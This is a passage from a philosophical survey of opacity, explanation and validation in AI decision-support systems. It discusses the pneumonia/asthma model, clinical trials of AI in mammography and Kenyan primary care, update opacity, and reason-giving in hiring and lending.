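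Shech and Tamir also disagree with Sullivan about what people come to understand through these models. Shech and Tamir suggest that people come to understand the relationships among features in the data, and that it is too much to expect such a model to show *why* a feature is predictive. Sullivan objects that, on this view, what people understand is the model itself. She thinks a model can help explain the world when researchers combine it with outside evidence, and that it usually supplies only a hypothesis until they do.

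Sullivan is right that relevance depends on the target, but her reply also brings her closer to her critics. She accepts that knowing which features count most is more useful for reducing link uncertainty, in her sense, than knowing the programming language. She says the central question is which aspects of a model people need to know about in a particular case. Räz and Beisbart could accept that question but would answer that people need to know much more than they do, whereas Sullivan thinks they generally know enough and should look for the rest of the evidence outside the model.

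### Mechanisms that the data leave open

Jensen thinks the debate has misnamed what is missing. Jensen compares machine-learning models to phenomenological models, which describe a regularity accurately without saying what produces it. In 1885, for example, Johann Balmer published a formula that gave the wavelengths of visible light from hydrogen, almost three decades before Niels Bohr's model of the atom explained them. Nobody doubted that the formula had a link to hydrogen. Jensen argues that a machine-learning model is likewise well grounded in data, but that people don't know the causal mechanisms behind the dependencies it has found. Jensen calls this mechanism uncertainty and concludes that Sullivan expects too much of such models when she treats them as sources of explanation. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, also compare machine-learning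 models to phenomenological models, and find that people build them mostly without regard to the theory of the field.

The pneumonia case fits Jensen's description well. The records did not show why patients with asthma died less often, and the pattern might or might not hold under a different treatment, depending on the reason.

McCormick (2026), in *Position*, gives a general argument that data of this sort cannot determine the mechanism. Scientists usually observe proxies rather than the causes they care about, and many different mechanisms can produce the same proxies. Nineteenth-century doctors who blamed disease on bad air had plenty of evidence, since foul-smelling districts had more disease and cleaning them up often improved people's health. But germs in the water and waste of those districts would produce the same pattern. More records of smells and deaths could not have decided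 between the theories, whereas comparing households with different water supplies or growing the germs in a laboratory could.

Suppose two mechanisms would generate exactly the same data but give different answers, A and B, to some question. Any method that uses only the data will answer A with probability *p* and B with probability *q*, and these probabilities are the same whichever mechanism is real. If A is correct, the method errs with probability 1 − *p*, and if B is correct, with probability 1 − *q*. These add up to 2 − (*p* + *q*), which is at least 1 because *p* + *q* cannot exceed 1. So the method is wrong at least half the time in at least one of the two cases. A larger sample does not help, because both mechanisms would generate the larger sample too.

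McCormick illustrates this with Gregor Mendel's peas. Mendel crossed plants with round yellow peas and plants with wrinkled green ones, then crossed their offspring with each other. His theory of inheritance predicts round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green peas in the ratio 9:3:3:1. A silly theory predicts the same ratio by supposing that two weighted coin tosses decide each pea's shape and colour, each with a 3/4 chance of the more common trait (so 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 are round and yellow). But if someone crosses one of the first-generation offspring with a wrinkled green plant, Mendel's theory predicts equal numbers of all four kinds, while the coin theory still predicts 9:3:3:1.

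In a simulation, McCormick trained 60 small networks on the second generation alone and had them make predictions about that further cross. Even among the networks that had tested best, predicted probabilities lay 0.095 from the group's average, where zero would mean complete agreement. When the training data included other crosses and recorded which cross each plant came from, the figure fell to 0.029. It is unsurprising that networks agree more about a cross after seeing examples of it, but the result illustrates McCormick's advice that scientists should collect data for which the rival mechanisms predict different results.

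This supports Jensen's diagnosis, because it shows how a model can fit its data perfectly and leave the mechanism open. But it supports Sullivan on the remedy. McCormick locates the gap between the world and the model's inputs, so the gap exists before the model runs. A person who followed every step from input to output would still not know which mechanism produced the inputs. Closing the gap requires new evidence or defensible assumptions from outside the model.

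Sullivan's term also seems better for decisions. If a safe trial had shown that patients with asthma did badly at home, doctors would have known whom to admit without knowing the mechanism. A doctor might also know that intensive care explains the low death rate and still not know how many patients would die without it. Knowing the mechanism matters to a decision mainly because it helps people judge whether a pattern will hold when they act on it.

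McCormick also warns that large language models tend to turn incompatible explanations into one fluent story. A list of several factors is no better unless it shows which explanations exclude each other and what evidence would distinguish them. McCormick leaves open the empirical question of how often current systems fail in this way.

### Overruling a system

People who use these systems have their own reasons to want to understand how they work. In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) starts from the fact that a person usually makes the final decision in high-risk settings. The accuracy of those decisions depends on both the system's accuracy and when the person follows or overrules it. Buijsman cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023) in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. One group worked unaided and was right 55.5% of the time. A second group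 could revise their answers after seeing those of a system that was 86% accurate, but they kept their first answer in 72% of disagreements with the system, and their final answers were right only 53.9% of the time.

It is hard to improve on a good system by overruling it. Suppose that a system makes yes-or-no recommendations and gets 900 cases out of 1,000 right. A doctor overrules it in half of the 100 cases where it was wrong and a tenth of the 900 where it was right. She corrects 50 decisions and spoils 90, which leaves 860 right, fewer than if she had always followed the system. To do better than the system, she needs some way of telling its errors from its successes. Seeing the grounds for its recommendations might give her one, but so might a list of its inputs. If she knows that the system has no information about whether a patient lives alone, she can correct for that without understanding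 how the system works.

The hotel experiment shows that accuracy is not enough, but not that explanations would have helped. Buijsman concedes that current explanations typically fall short of this goal, and does not conclude that hospitals must give up opaque systems. The *decision* must be explainable, so an opaque system is acceptable if it supports people who can explain their decision without referring to it, but not if it largely makes the decision and leaves them to check its outputs.

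Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, argue that transparency also makes doctors better at their work. They imagine a doctor who prefers one treatment while a system recommends another. She sees that the recommendation rests partly on the patient's ethnicity, looks into it, and learns of a genetic risk she had overlooked. If the system had been a black box with an excellent record, she would have had to either stick to her own judgement, knowing it was more likely to be wrong, or abandon it without knowing what was wrong with it.

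Some explanations are less useful. Lim and colleagues discuss an example from Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), in which a system recommends palliative care over chemotherapy for a man named Hal, largely because he likes badminton. Hal cannot tell whether badminton is a proxy for something that matters or an accident of the data. Lim and colleagues reply that designers should make clear how relevant reasons enter a recommendation, and that doctors need training in how to use explanations. They claim only that transparency is valuable, and accept that greater accuracy could outweigh it.

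The doctor and Hal each learned from their explanations which link to check, a real benefit that an opaque model would not have provided. But the explanations could not confirm the links. The doctor looked up the connection between ethnicity and the disease and found independent evidence for it in medical research, while Hal had nothing to look up.

In *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) make the stronger claim that a doctor who relies on an opaque system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return does not know whether it will, even if the system is reliable and its prediction is correct. They argue that the doctor is lucky if his belief is true, because systems sometimes malfunction, he cannot check this output, and a great deal depends on it. Their argument builds on a familiar idea in the theory of knowledge, that a person knows something only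 if their belief could not easily have been false. They apply this test relative to the doctor's own perspective, and think his belief could easily have been false despite his evidence that the system is reliable.

A sceptic could point to blood tests. Few doctors could explain in detail how a laboratory analyser measures potassium, yet they seem to know a patient's potassium level when they read the result. One can fairly reply that laboratories run control samples and can repeat a surprising test, but that reply makes knowledge depend on being able to check a system's output rather than on seeing inside the system. Doctors also do not always need knowledge to act well. It may be reasonable to offer further treatment because a cancer has a substantial chance of returning, without knowing whether it will.

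### What reading the pneumonia models revealed

The pneumonia project is the best evidence for openness. The test results showed no sign of a problem with asthma, and the group noticed it only because one of the models was readable.

The group could have found the fault without reading the neural network's weights, by entering the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and comparing the scores. But someone would first have had to think of asthma, and with 46 findings that can also act in combination, nobody can test everything. A readable model can reveal a fault that nobody suspected, and can do so before anyone comes to harm. A trial of the neural network might have revealed the fault only after doctors had sent patients with asthma home.

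Reading the rule was not enough to reject it, however. "Asthma lowers the risk" has the same form as "young patients with plenty of oxygen in their blood have a low risk", and both were true of the records. The group rejected the asthma rule and kept the other because doctors knew that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia. A reader without that knowledge might have taken the asthma rule for a discovery. The group also overlooked chronic lung disease and chest pain, even though its models were readable.

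Research into the inner workings of neural networks may eventually make them as readable as those rules. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the optimistic view that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand. But they propose judging an explanation's faithfulness by how well it fits the *model*. If the pneumonia network did learn the asthma pattern, a perfectly faithful explanation of the network would include the claim that asthma lowers the risk. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, identifies a related source of confusion. When AI researchers speak of a "representation" in a network, they mean a pattern of activity inside it, and showing that the pattern stands for anything in the world requires a further argument.

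Inspecting a model is therefore better for exposing a bad link than for establishing a good one. If a model relies on something that plainly has no bearing on the target, or bears on it in the wrong direction, a knowledgeable reader has grounds to reject it. But the link may be broken even when every feature looks sensible. Suppose the group had deleted asthma and every other suspicious pattern from its logistic regression. The remaining weights would all have made medical sense, but a doctor reading them would still have learned nothing about treatment at home.

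## The view that tested accuracy is enough

Testing a model might show that its link to the target is sound even if reading the model cannot, and a model that passes the right tests might not need to be read. The philosopher Alex John London defended this view in 2019 by comparing opaque AI with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers still do not know why lithium stabilises mood. In *The Deception of Certainty*, Funer (2022) describes London as holding that such treatments are the norm in modern medicine.

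London also thinks that a plausible explanation can do harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) summarises the proposal as holding that hospitals should judge AI models by the same evidence as other medical interventions, preferably randomised trials, which measure what happens to patients as well as how accurately a model predicts.

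### Trust in the process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reach a similar position from the theory of knowledge. On their view, computational reliabilism, a doctor is justified in believing a system's result if a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can follow that process. In their hypothetical example, a doctor may trust a chemotherapy dose calculated by an opaque system, dose-AI, because the system is reliable, meaning it gets doses right most of the time. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, calls the view externalist because the justification does not depend on showing how the algorithm works.

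Evidence of reliability comes from four sources: tests against known solutions and experimental data, checks that a result is not an artefact of how the model was built, the system's record in use, and the judgement of experts. Durán and Jongsma add transparency as another indicator but deny that it could be enough alone. Suppose that a second program lists the findings on which dose-AI relied. The doctor cannot follow the second program either, so she needs a reason to trust it too. This is a good argument against relying on untested post-hoc explanations, but a weak one against a model that people can read directly, like the pneumonia rules.

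Grote finds computational reliabilism too vague to guide anyone. Its formal definition requires only that a reliable system's next results are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable system that has been lucky so far. A system could pass by being slightly better than a poor one. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) offers a more demanding version, in which a reliable process usually gives adequate results across the kinds of cases people use it for. Someone still has to decide what counts as "usually" and how finely to divide the cases.

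In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) describes the Validation View, the view that a clinician is justified in using an opaque AI device's output to make decisions if the device has passed the safety and reliability standards that apply to drugs and medical devices. On the rival Explanation View, she also needs a post-hoc explanation that lets her understand why the system produced that output. The two views disagree only about validated systems that come without explanations.

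Durán and Jongsma think that trust in a result is necessary but not sufficient for acting on it, so they do not go as far as the Validation View might suggest. For example, two doctors may both accept an accurate prediction that a premature baby is at raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, but one gives antibiotics immediately and the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

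### What each kind of test establishes

Developers usually start with held-out data, which they set aside before training and use only for testing, as the pneumonia group did with 4,352 of its records. A good result shows that the model has learned patterns that hold for new cases from the same source. It can show that the model ranks patients well and that its probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% die.

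The weakness of this view is that held-out data share the quirks of the training data. Grote cites DeGrave and colleagues, who studied models that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of the models relied on text printed on the image, the image's edges or the position of the patient's shoulders. If those features correlate with the disease in the training images, they probably also do in held-out images from the same hospitals.

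External validation, which tests the model on patients from other places or times, can expose this kind of fault. Grote, Genin and Sullivan note in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that models that are impressively accurate in training conditions often fail unexpectedly in use. In one of Grote's examples, a model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during its development, but in a Thai hospital it could not grade many of the images because the lighting was poor. Durán and Jongsma mention that Watson for Oncology, a system that advised on cancer treatment, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

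External validation still tests only predictions. A model could predict perfectly which patients will get worse without telling doctors anything they could act on. To find out whether a system improves care, researchers can randomly give it to some clinicians or patients and not others, then compare decisions and outcomes, as Cooper and colleagues proposed for the pneumonia models.

Evidence on how these systems affect care is scarce. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, report that models do well on existing records but that few studies have had clinicians use them and measured the effect on care. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, another systematic review, includes 11 studies, five of which reported patient outcomes.

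### Trials in Sweden and Kenya

The Swedish MASAI trial is good evidence for London's position. In standard breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. According to Lund University, the trial used an AI system to mark suspicious findings for radiologists and give each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers and colleagues (2026) compared this arrangement with standard reading by counting interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Finding more harmless tumours would not by itself improve a system's result on this measure.

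The trial randomised 105,934 women. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (about 82 women) and 1.76 without (about 93). Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to rule out that AI support was worse by more than a set margin, and it did. This is a weaker result than showing that AI reduces interval cancers. According to Epocrates, a reference service for doctors, standard reading caught 73.8% of cancers and AI-supported reading caught significantly more, while both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Radiologists also had less reading to do.

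These results did not require anyone to explain a risk score, but at least one radiologist still looked at every mammogram and could examine whatever the system had marked. The trial therefore supports using an opaque system alongside people who can check the image themselves. It provides weaker evidence for giving doctors a number they can only accept or reject.

A trial in Kenya had a less encouraging result. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes in the background (Michigan Public, 2026). At 16 clinics, they randomised 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma in medicine, to work with or without the tool. The officers saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14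 days.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, Agweyu and colleagues found that the odds of failure were 23% *lower* with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore could not distinguish a modest benefit from no benefit. Epocrates reports that detecting a modest benefit in such a setting would take more than 100,000 patients.

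The clinicians' notes did improve. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they found the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with AI, while the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. An earlier study of the same tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom and colleagues, 2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in whether officers used antibiotics correctly or started treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure.

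A study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, suggests one reason notes might improve more than care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, had health workers draft a care plan for each patient and then revise it after reading feedback from a language model. A physician separately examined and treated the same patient, then judged both plans without knowing which was which. Neither plan affected the patient's care, so the study measured the quality of decisions but not their outcomes.

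The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients and overwhelmingly found the feedback helpful. Academic physicians who saw only the written notes also preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory results showed that the feedback led workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add tests for anaemia and urinary infections that came back negative. It did not significantly increase the number of these conditions they detected.

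Abaluck and colleagues point out that someone reviewing notes cannot account for what the clinician missed or left out. A language model working from the same notes has the same limitation, so it can make a plan fit the notes better without making it fit the patient any better. This is a problem for the Validation View, because a hospital that relied on the academic reviewers would have approved the system, while one that relied on the physicians in the clinic might not have. The better ratings in Kenya also came from reviews of documentation.

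All of these tests concern the evidential link. A good result gives a doctor reason to rely on a system for the decision the researchers tested, in patients like those they studied. A test on records involves no doctor, so it cannot show whether the causal link holds. A randomised trial measures a causal effect, but only the average effect of *offering* the support. In Kenya, Agweyu and colleagues reviewed 1,000 visits in which the tool had raised a red alert, its most serious warning. Officers followed its advice fully in 195, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Even an officer who followed the advice might have made the same decision without it.

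### From the average to the patient

A model can be accurate on average and still be seriously wrong about some patients. In an invented example, a model estimates a 10% risk of dying for each of 1,000 people, 100 of whom have kidney disease.

| Patients with a score of 10% | Number | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without kidney disease | 900 | 90 | 72 | 8% |
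| With kidney disease | 100 | 10 | 28 | 28% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10% |

The predicted risk exactly matches the death rate for the whole group, but patients with kidney disease have almost three times the predicted risk. This error could also make the score wrong on average at a hospital where kidney disease is more common. If 400 of every 1,000 patients with this score had kidney disease, 160 would die (0.08 × 600 + 0.28 × 400) instead of the predicted 100.

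Defenders of validation can answer that developers should test such groups separately. In *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, Kelly (2026) proposes that developers report accuracy and calibration by age, sex, ethnicity and clinical subtype, and that hospitals act when a group's results get worse. This would catch the error in the table, provided someone had thought to look at kidney disease. Kelly concedes that groups defined by several characteristics at once may be too small to test.

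Subgroup testing would not have caught the asthma problem, because the low scores for patients with asthma matched the hospital records. A defender can fairly reply that nobody had validated the pneumonia network for deciding who could go home, and that hospitals should use a system only for the decision it has been tested for. That is sound advice, but to follow it, someone has to notice that the test and the decision concern different things. The pneumonia researchers noticed this only after reading a rule.

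Even a well-chosen subgroup contains people who differ from each other. Funer calls the distance between statistical findings and a particular patient an "epistemic gap", which a doctor narrows with background knowledge. Grote similarly argues that a model's overall performance may not establish its reliability in an individual case. Both problems also arise outside AI, since a drug that works on average may fail a particular patient. Grote's more distinctive objection is that trial results for drugs usually carry over to ordinary practice better than results for models do, because a model may perform much worse at another hospital in the same city.

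This objection is a reason to do more testing, at each hospital if necessary, but not by itself a reason to provide explanations. Grote accepts that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new settings, but he thinks it helps developers find faults before a model reaches patients and helps doctors judge when to overrule the model. He is sceptical of heat maps for this purpose because they show a doctor where to look but not what to look for there.

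Grote prefers models that are interpretable by design, and he distinguishes a strong and a moderate form of this approach. The strong form uses only simple models, such as short decision trees, and he doubts that it is feasible for many clinical tasks. The moderate form combines deep learning with parts that people can interpret. His main example is a network for reading mammograms, by Barnett and colleagues (2021), which imitates how radiologists reason from earlier cases. Such a design could show a radiologist that the network had compared a growth with the wrong sort of case. A trial like MASAI would be needed to test whether women would do better as a result.

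Holm's objection to the Validation View concerns conversations with patients. He borrows an example from Bjerring and Busch's *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, in which an opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer. It recommends removing both breasts and lists the expected side effects. Her doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate but not why it rates this treatment as more likely to succeed than the others. Holm argues that this is too little information for doctor and patient to decide together. He allows that validation may be enough for other medical decisions.

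Durán and Jongsma would have the system list several suitable treatments and the doctor explain the implications of each instead of explaining the algorithm. That would meet much of the woman's need. If she asks what "success" means, or whether the developers tested the system on women of her age with her type of tumour, a good validation report can provide the answer. But it cannot show which facts about her own case put this operation at the top of the list. She might want to know that so she can spot a mistake, regardless of any duty the doctor has to give her reasons.

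When a doctor disagrees with a system, computational reliabilism seems to imply that the more reliable of the two should prevail. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, replies that it is often unclear which is more reliable. The system might do better across the whole population while the doctor does better with local patients or a particular disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison over another.

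### When the system changes

A test also applies to a particular version of a system. Developers often retrain models because patients, equipment and record-keeping change, which may make a model less accurate if it isn't retrained. Hatherley describes a doctor who sees two patients who are identical in every relevant respect, one before an update and one after. She enters the same details for both and receives different diagnoses. Two hospitals that retrain the same system on their own data could also receive different diagnoses for identical patients, even on the same day.

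Hatherley calls this problem update opacity. It occurs when experts cannot tell, by inspecting a model, why its current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. The new diagnosis may be a correction or a new mistake, and experts cannot assume it is a correction just because the model is newer. The usual post-hoc explanations do not help much because they describe only the current version.

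The obvious reply is to validate each update, as Kelly's proposal requires. Hatherley agrees validation is essential but thinks it addresses only part of the problem. People learn from experience when to trust a system, and an update can make that experience misleading. He cites Bansal and colleagues (2019), who found that updates could sharply reduce the accuracy of people and systems working together until the people adjusted.

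One might object that human experts also change their minds, and that clinical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. Hatherley grants that this can cause the same problem, as it did when advice about protective equipment kept changing early in the Covid-19 pandemic. But a colleague can answer questions about a change of mind. Small updates can also alter a model's behaviour dramatically, and one model may affect millions of decisions.

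Hatherley considers several remedies, none of them complete. Developers could issue an "update card" that lists changes in the training data, accuracy and known biases, but it would contain little information about any particular patient. New explanation methods could compare two versions of a model directly, though they might be as unfaithful as existing ones. Developers could also favour updates with a high compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right.

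Suppose the old version is right about 900 patients in 1,000 and the new one about 930, so validation shows accuracy rising from 90% to 93%. If the new version is right about only 855 of those 900 patients, its compatibility score is 855/900 = 0.95, and it is now wrong about 45 patients whom the old version got right. A doctor who had learned to trust the system with patients like those 45 would have no warning. But a developer who insisted on perfect compatibility would have to reject this update, even though it corrects 75 errors.

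## The view that a decision needs reasons that justify it

A good test record can show that a system is usually right without showing what makes a particular decision right. Suppose a parole board refuses to release a prisoner because a psychiatrist with an excellent record predicts that he will reoffend. The prisoner and his family will still want to know what about him makes him dangerous. If the board releases him, the public may want to know why he is no longer dangerous.

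The question "why did the board refuse?" can be about what moved the board, or about what, if anything, made refusal the right decision. Philosophers call the considerations that someone acts on *motivating reasons*, and the facts that count for or against an action *normative reasons*. The two can differ. If a man eats spinach because he wrongly thinks it is a good source of iron, that belief is his motivating reason. The fact that vegetables are healthy is a normative reason for him to eat spinach, even if he never considers it. Causal links concern motivating reasons, and evidential links concern normative ones.

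### Justification in place of transparency

Some philosophers conclude that people should ask for *algorithmic justifiability*, a system's ability to help people understand why an output is correct, if it is, instead of asking how the system reached it. They imagine an opaque model that makes a recommendation and a second model, trained on medicine, moral philosophy and other relevant subjects, that writes an argument for it. The argument need not describe how the first model worked.

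In their main example, Dave has late-stage cancer and a few months to live. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy might give him a few more years, but they would cause mouth ulcers and loss of appetite. Dave comes from a culture centred on food, and he would see little point in living if he could not enjoy meals with his community. His physician, Susan, favours chemotherapy. She recorded his background in the notes but overlooked what it might mean for the decision. The system recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnicity.

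A transparent system would tell Susan and Dave that ethnicity had affected the recommendation. That sounds like discrimination, and Dave might choose chemotherapy in protest, which would be the wrong choice for him. A justifiable system would point out that chemotherapy could spoil the meals he lives for. Palliative care is right for Dave because of what he values, and his ethnicity is only a proxy for that. Models that learn from correlations often reach correct decisions through proxies, so even a faithful explanation may leave out what makes the decision correct. (The second model doesn't know what Dave values either. It can only suggest a question for Susan to ask him.)

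A critic could object that only accuracy matters. Suppose system A gets 99% of yes-or-no cases right but gives no arguments, while system B gets 80% right and gives an argument for each answer. If they disagree about a patient, it seems that Susan should follow A. Defenders of justifiability reply that B's argument might reveal a fact showing that A has made one of its rare mistakes.

B's argument might justify siding with B, but only if it were very strong evidence. If A is right 99% of the time, B is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, then A is right and B wrong in 0.99 × 0.20 = 19.8% of cases, and B is right and A wrong in 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.8%. When they disagree, A is therefore about 25 times as likely to be right. To reverse those odds, an argument as convincing as B's would have to be more than 25 times as common when B is right as when B is wrong. If it were only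 twice as common, the chance that B is right would rise from about 4% to about 7.5%.

Defenders expect a large difference, because an argument for a wrong answer must contain a false premise or a bad inference, which an expert can catch. They grant that people will sometimes fall for bad arguments, but think people are even worse at finding the faults in their own reasoning without help. Whether they are right depends on how people respond to the support they are shown, which experiments can test.

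Bank loans raise a different problem, which is inconsistency between applicants. Sam, who is Black and has a credit score of 680, applies for a loan. The bank's model rejects him, and the second model's stated reason is that his score is below 720. The bank rejects similar white applicants only if they score below 660. Either threshold is reasonable on its own, so a banker who sees one case at a time will not notice anything wrong. Defenders of justifiability recommend regular audits to check that the bank's stated reasons are consistent across applicants. They add that reading the model would not settle whether it is fair. A model that accurately predicts repayment may use race, or something correlated with it, because past injustice has affected people's ability to repay.

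An audit would help, but it raises the causal question again, because an auditor who compares stated thresholds with decisions is testing whether those thresholds govern the decisions. The second model could also cite other sensible reasons for the white applicants' loans, such as one applicant's savings and another's steady job. The stated reasons would then be consistent with each other, and the auditor might have to change Sam's race in the data and run the model again to find the bias.

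Defenders also argue that only the banker's reasoning has to be fair, not the algorithm's, and that she will base her decision on the argument the system supplies. This too requires a causal link, between the argument and her decision. If she approves whatever the first model recommends, the argument has no effect.

Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) give another reason to care about how a decision is made. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, they argue that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, covering both what decision-makers believe and how they act. They argue that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties, and that this counts heavily against using opaque ones. If they are right, a sound argument for rejecting Sam, written after the model had rejected him, would not make up for a failure to consider his case properly.

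### When a manager and a system disagree

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that explanations should name the grounds on which a system relied. They start from the condition that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she is in a position to know what she is doing under the relevant description. Someone who flicks a light switch and unknowingly electrocutes a neighbour may be responsible for flicking the switch but is not directly responsible for the electrocution.

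The main example is Herbert, a manager choosing candidates for a senior job. He reads the ten applications that a hiring system ranked highest and puts April, a Black woman, in his top three because of her work experience, grades from Yale, foreign language and time abroad. The system leaves her out of its own top three and does not explain why. A trustworthy organisation has accredited the system, but Herbert knows that such systems can have hidden faults.

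The system may be biased against Black women, or it may have detected that people with April's combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, and his own reasons are good but not conclusive. He may discriminate against April if he follows the system, or harm the company if he follows his own judgement. Baum and colleagues conclude that either choice would be arbitrary and that he would not be directly responsible for it in the relevant sense.

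Baum and colleagues see a dilemma for anyone who gives a human the final say over an opaque system. If the human and the system agree, the recommendation is pointless, and if they disagree, the human cannot make good use of it. The first half goes too far, because agreement from a reliable system should make Herbert more confident. Baum and colleagues concede that the second half does not hold if either the human or the system has a clearly better record, but they reply that the records may be equally good or hard to establish. That is plausible in hiring, where nobody sees how the rejected candidates would have done.

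Baum and colleagues think Herbert needs a reason explanation, which would list the most important information behind the recommendation, how much weight each piece had, and whether it counted for or against April. A hiring system has no motives, so they use "motivating reason" loosely, for information that plays a certain role in producing the output. The explanation would let Herbert find out what the disagreement is about. It might be about a fact, such as whether April has more experience than the other candidates, or the system might use the same facts as Herbert but in a different way.

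Baum and colleagues illustrate the second possibility by supposing that April's mother bribed Yale to admit April. The system stops counting the Yale degree in April's favour and also counts the bribe against her, as evidence of poor moral integrity. Herbert, whom they describe as a man of low moral character, disregards the degree too, but he counts the bribe in her favour because it shows that her family is rich and well connected. He might be given a counterfactual explanation that the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. That would be true, but it would not show whether the bribe cancelled the value of her degree, counted against her in its own right, or both.

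Baum and colleagues want the system to give its actual reasons, good or bad, because those reasons can reveal its mistakes. In a simpler version of the story, the system ranks April lower because of her college, her hobbies and her zip code. From that list, Herbert might realise that the college is historically Black and the neighbourhood mostly Black. A justifiable system could instead give him the respectable argument that candidates like April soon leave, even if something else had lowered her ranking.

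So a proxy that would mislead Dave could help Herbert. Dave's system gave the right recommendation, and the proxy might have led him to reject it. Herbert's system may be wrong, and the proxy could alert him to that. People usually do not know in advance which situation they are in, so they have reason to want both the system's grounds and an argument that those grounds are good.

The reasons for a decision may be hard to obtain. Baum and colleagues accept that a neural network may have nothing like a reasoning process, or may have one too complex for people to understand. They suggest building a simpler system that gives similar recommendations in similar cases and attributing reasons to that system. But two systems can agree on many cases while relying on different information, so researchers would still have to test whether the original system has the same reasons as the simpler one.

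### Whether an output is a good reason

Even if Herbert knew why the system had ranked April low, he would have to decide how much the ranking should count. Babushkina addresses this question with an example in which you will adopt an animal if it is a dog. You cannot see the animal and have only the output of an image classifier, which has a high advertised success rate and gives a high percentage for "dog". Unknown to you, the classifier recognises wolves by the snow in the background, like the network in Sullivan's example, so it might mistake a wolf on grass for a dog.

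Adoption is the right choice because the animal is in fact a dog. The output supports adoption only if it is a good reason to believe that the animal is a dog. If it is not a good reason, you don't yet know enough to decide, but you haven't learned that the animal is a wolf.

Babushkina infers that people have a duty to evaluate an AI output as a reason before acting on it. Debates about responsibility for AI often concern whom to blame after something goes wrong, but she thinks more attention should go to what a person needs to know beforehand to avoid harm. A parent who brings home a wolf has failed in this duty, even if they are fully prepared to take the blame.

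She doubts that outputs of this kind are good reasons. She compares relying on them to asking a random person in the street or flipping a coin, and concludes that nobody should use AI in a decision without another way to check the truth. The comparison is too harsh, because a coin lands heads as often for wolves as for dogs and so gives no evidence about the animal. If a classifier answers "dog" for 95% of dogs and 5% of wolves, and the two are equally common, that answer raises the chance that the animal is a dog from 50% to 95%.

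However, those error rates have to hold for animals photographed in similar conditions, and the snow is a reason to doubt that they do. Unless the classifier is calibrated on similar images, the percentage in the output also may not be the chance that the animal is a dog. Babushkina's duty therefore makes sense as a duty to check that the output is reliable for the case at hand. A hospital could do much of this checking for its doctors, who could hardly do it for each patient.

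### Reasons that leave the choice open

The arguments so far assume that one decision is correct. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses choices in which the reasons establish neither that one option is better nor that the options are equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career may be better, but they do not seem exactly equal. If they were, a tiny pay rise for lawyers would make law the better choice.

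Philosophers disagree about how to choose in such cases. Some think the difficulty comes from vagueness. If "a good career" has several legitimate meanings, a person can settle on one and compare the careers by it. Ruth Chang thinks instead that the options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In her view, a person can create a new reason to become a clarinettist by committing to being one.

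Kozlovski raises the problem for meaningful human control, a framework that requires AI systems to respond to the human reasons relevant to a situation. One proposal within the framework is that systems should respond only to normative reasons and ignore their users' bad motives. But in Raz's example the normative reasons themselves may fail to decide the matter, so the system would still need some way to choose.

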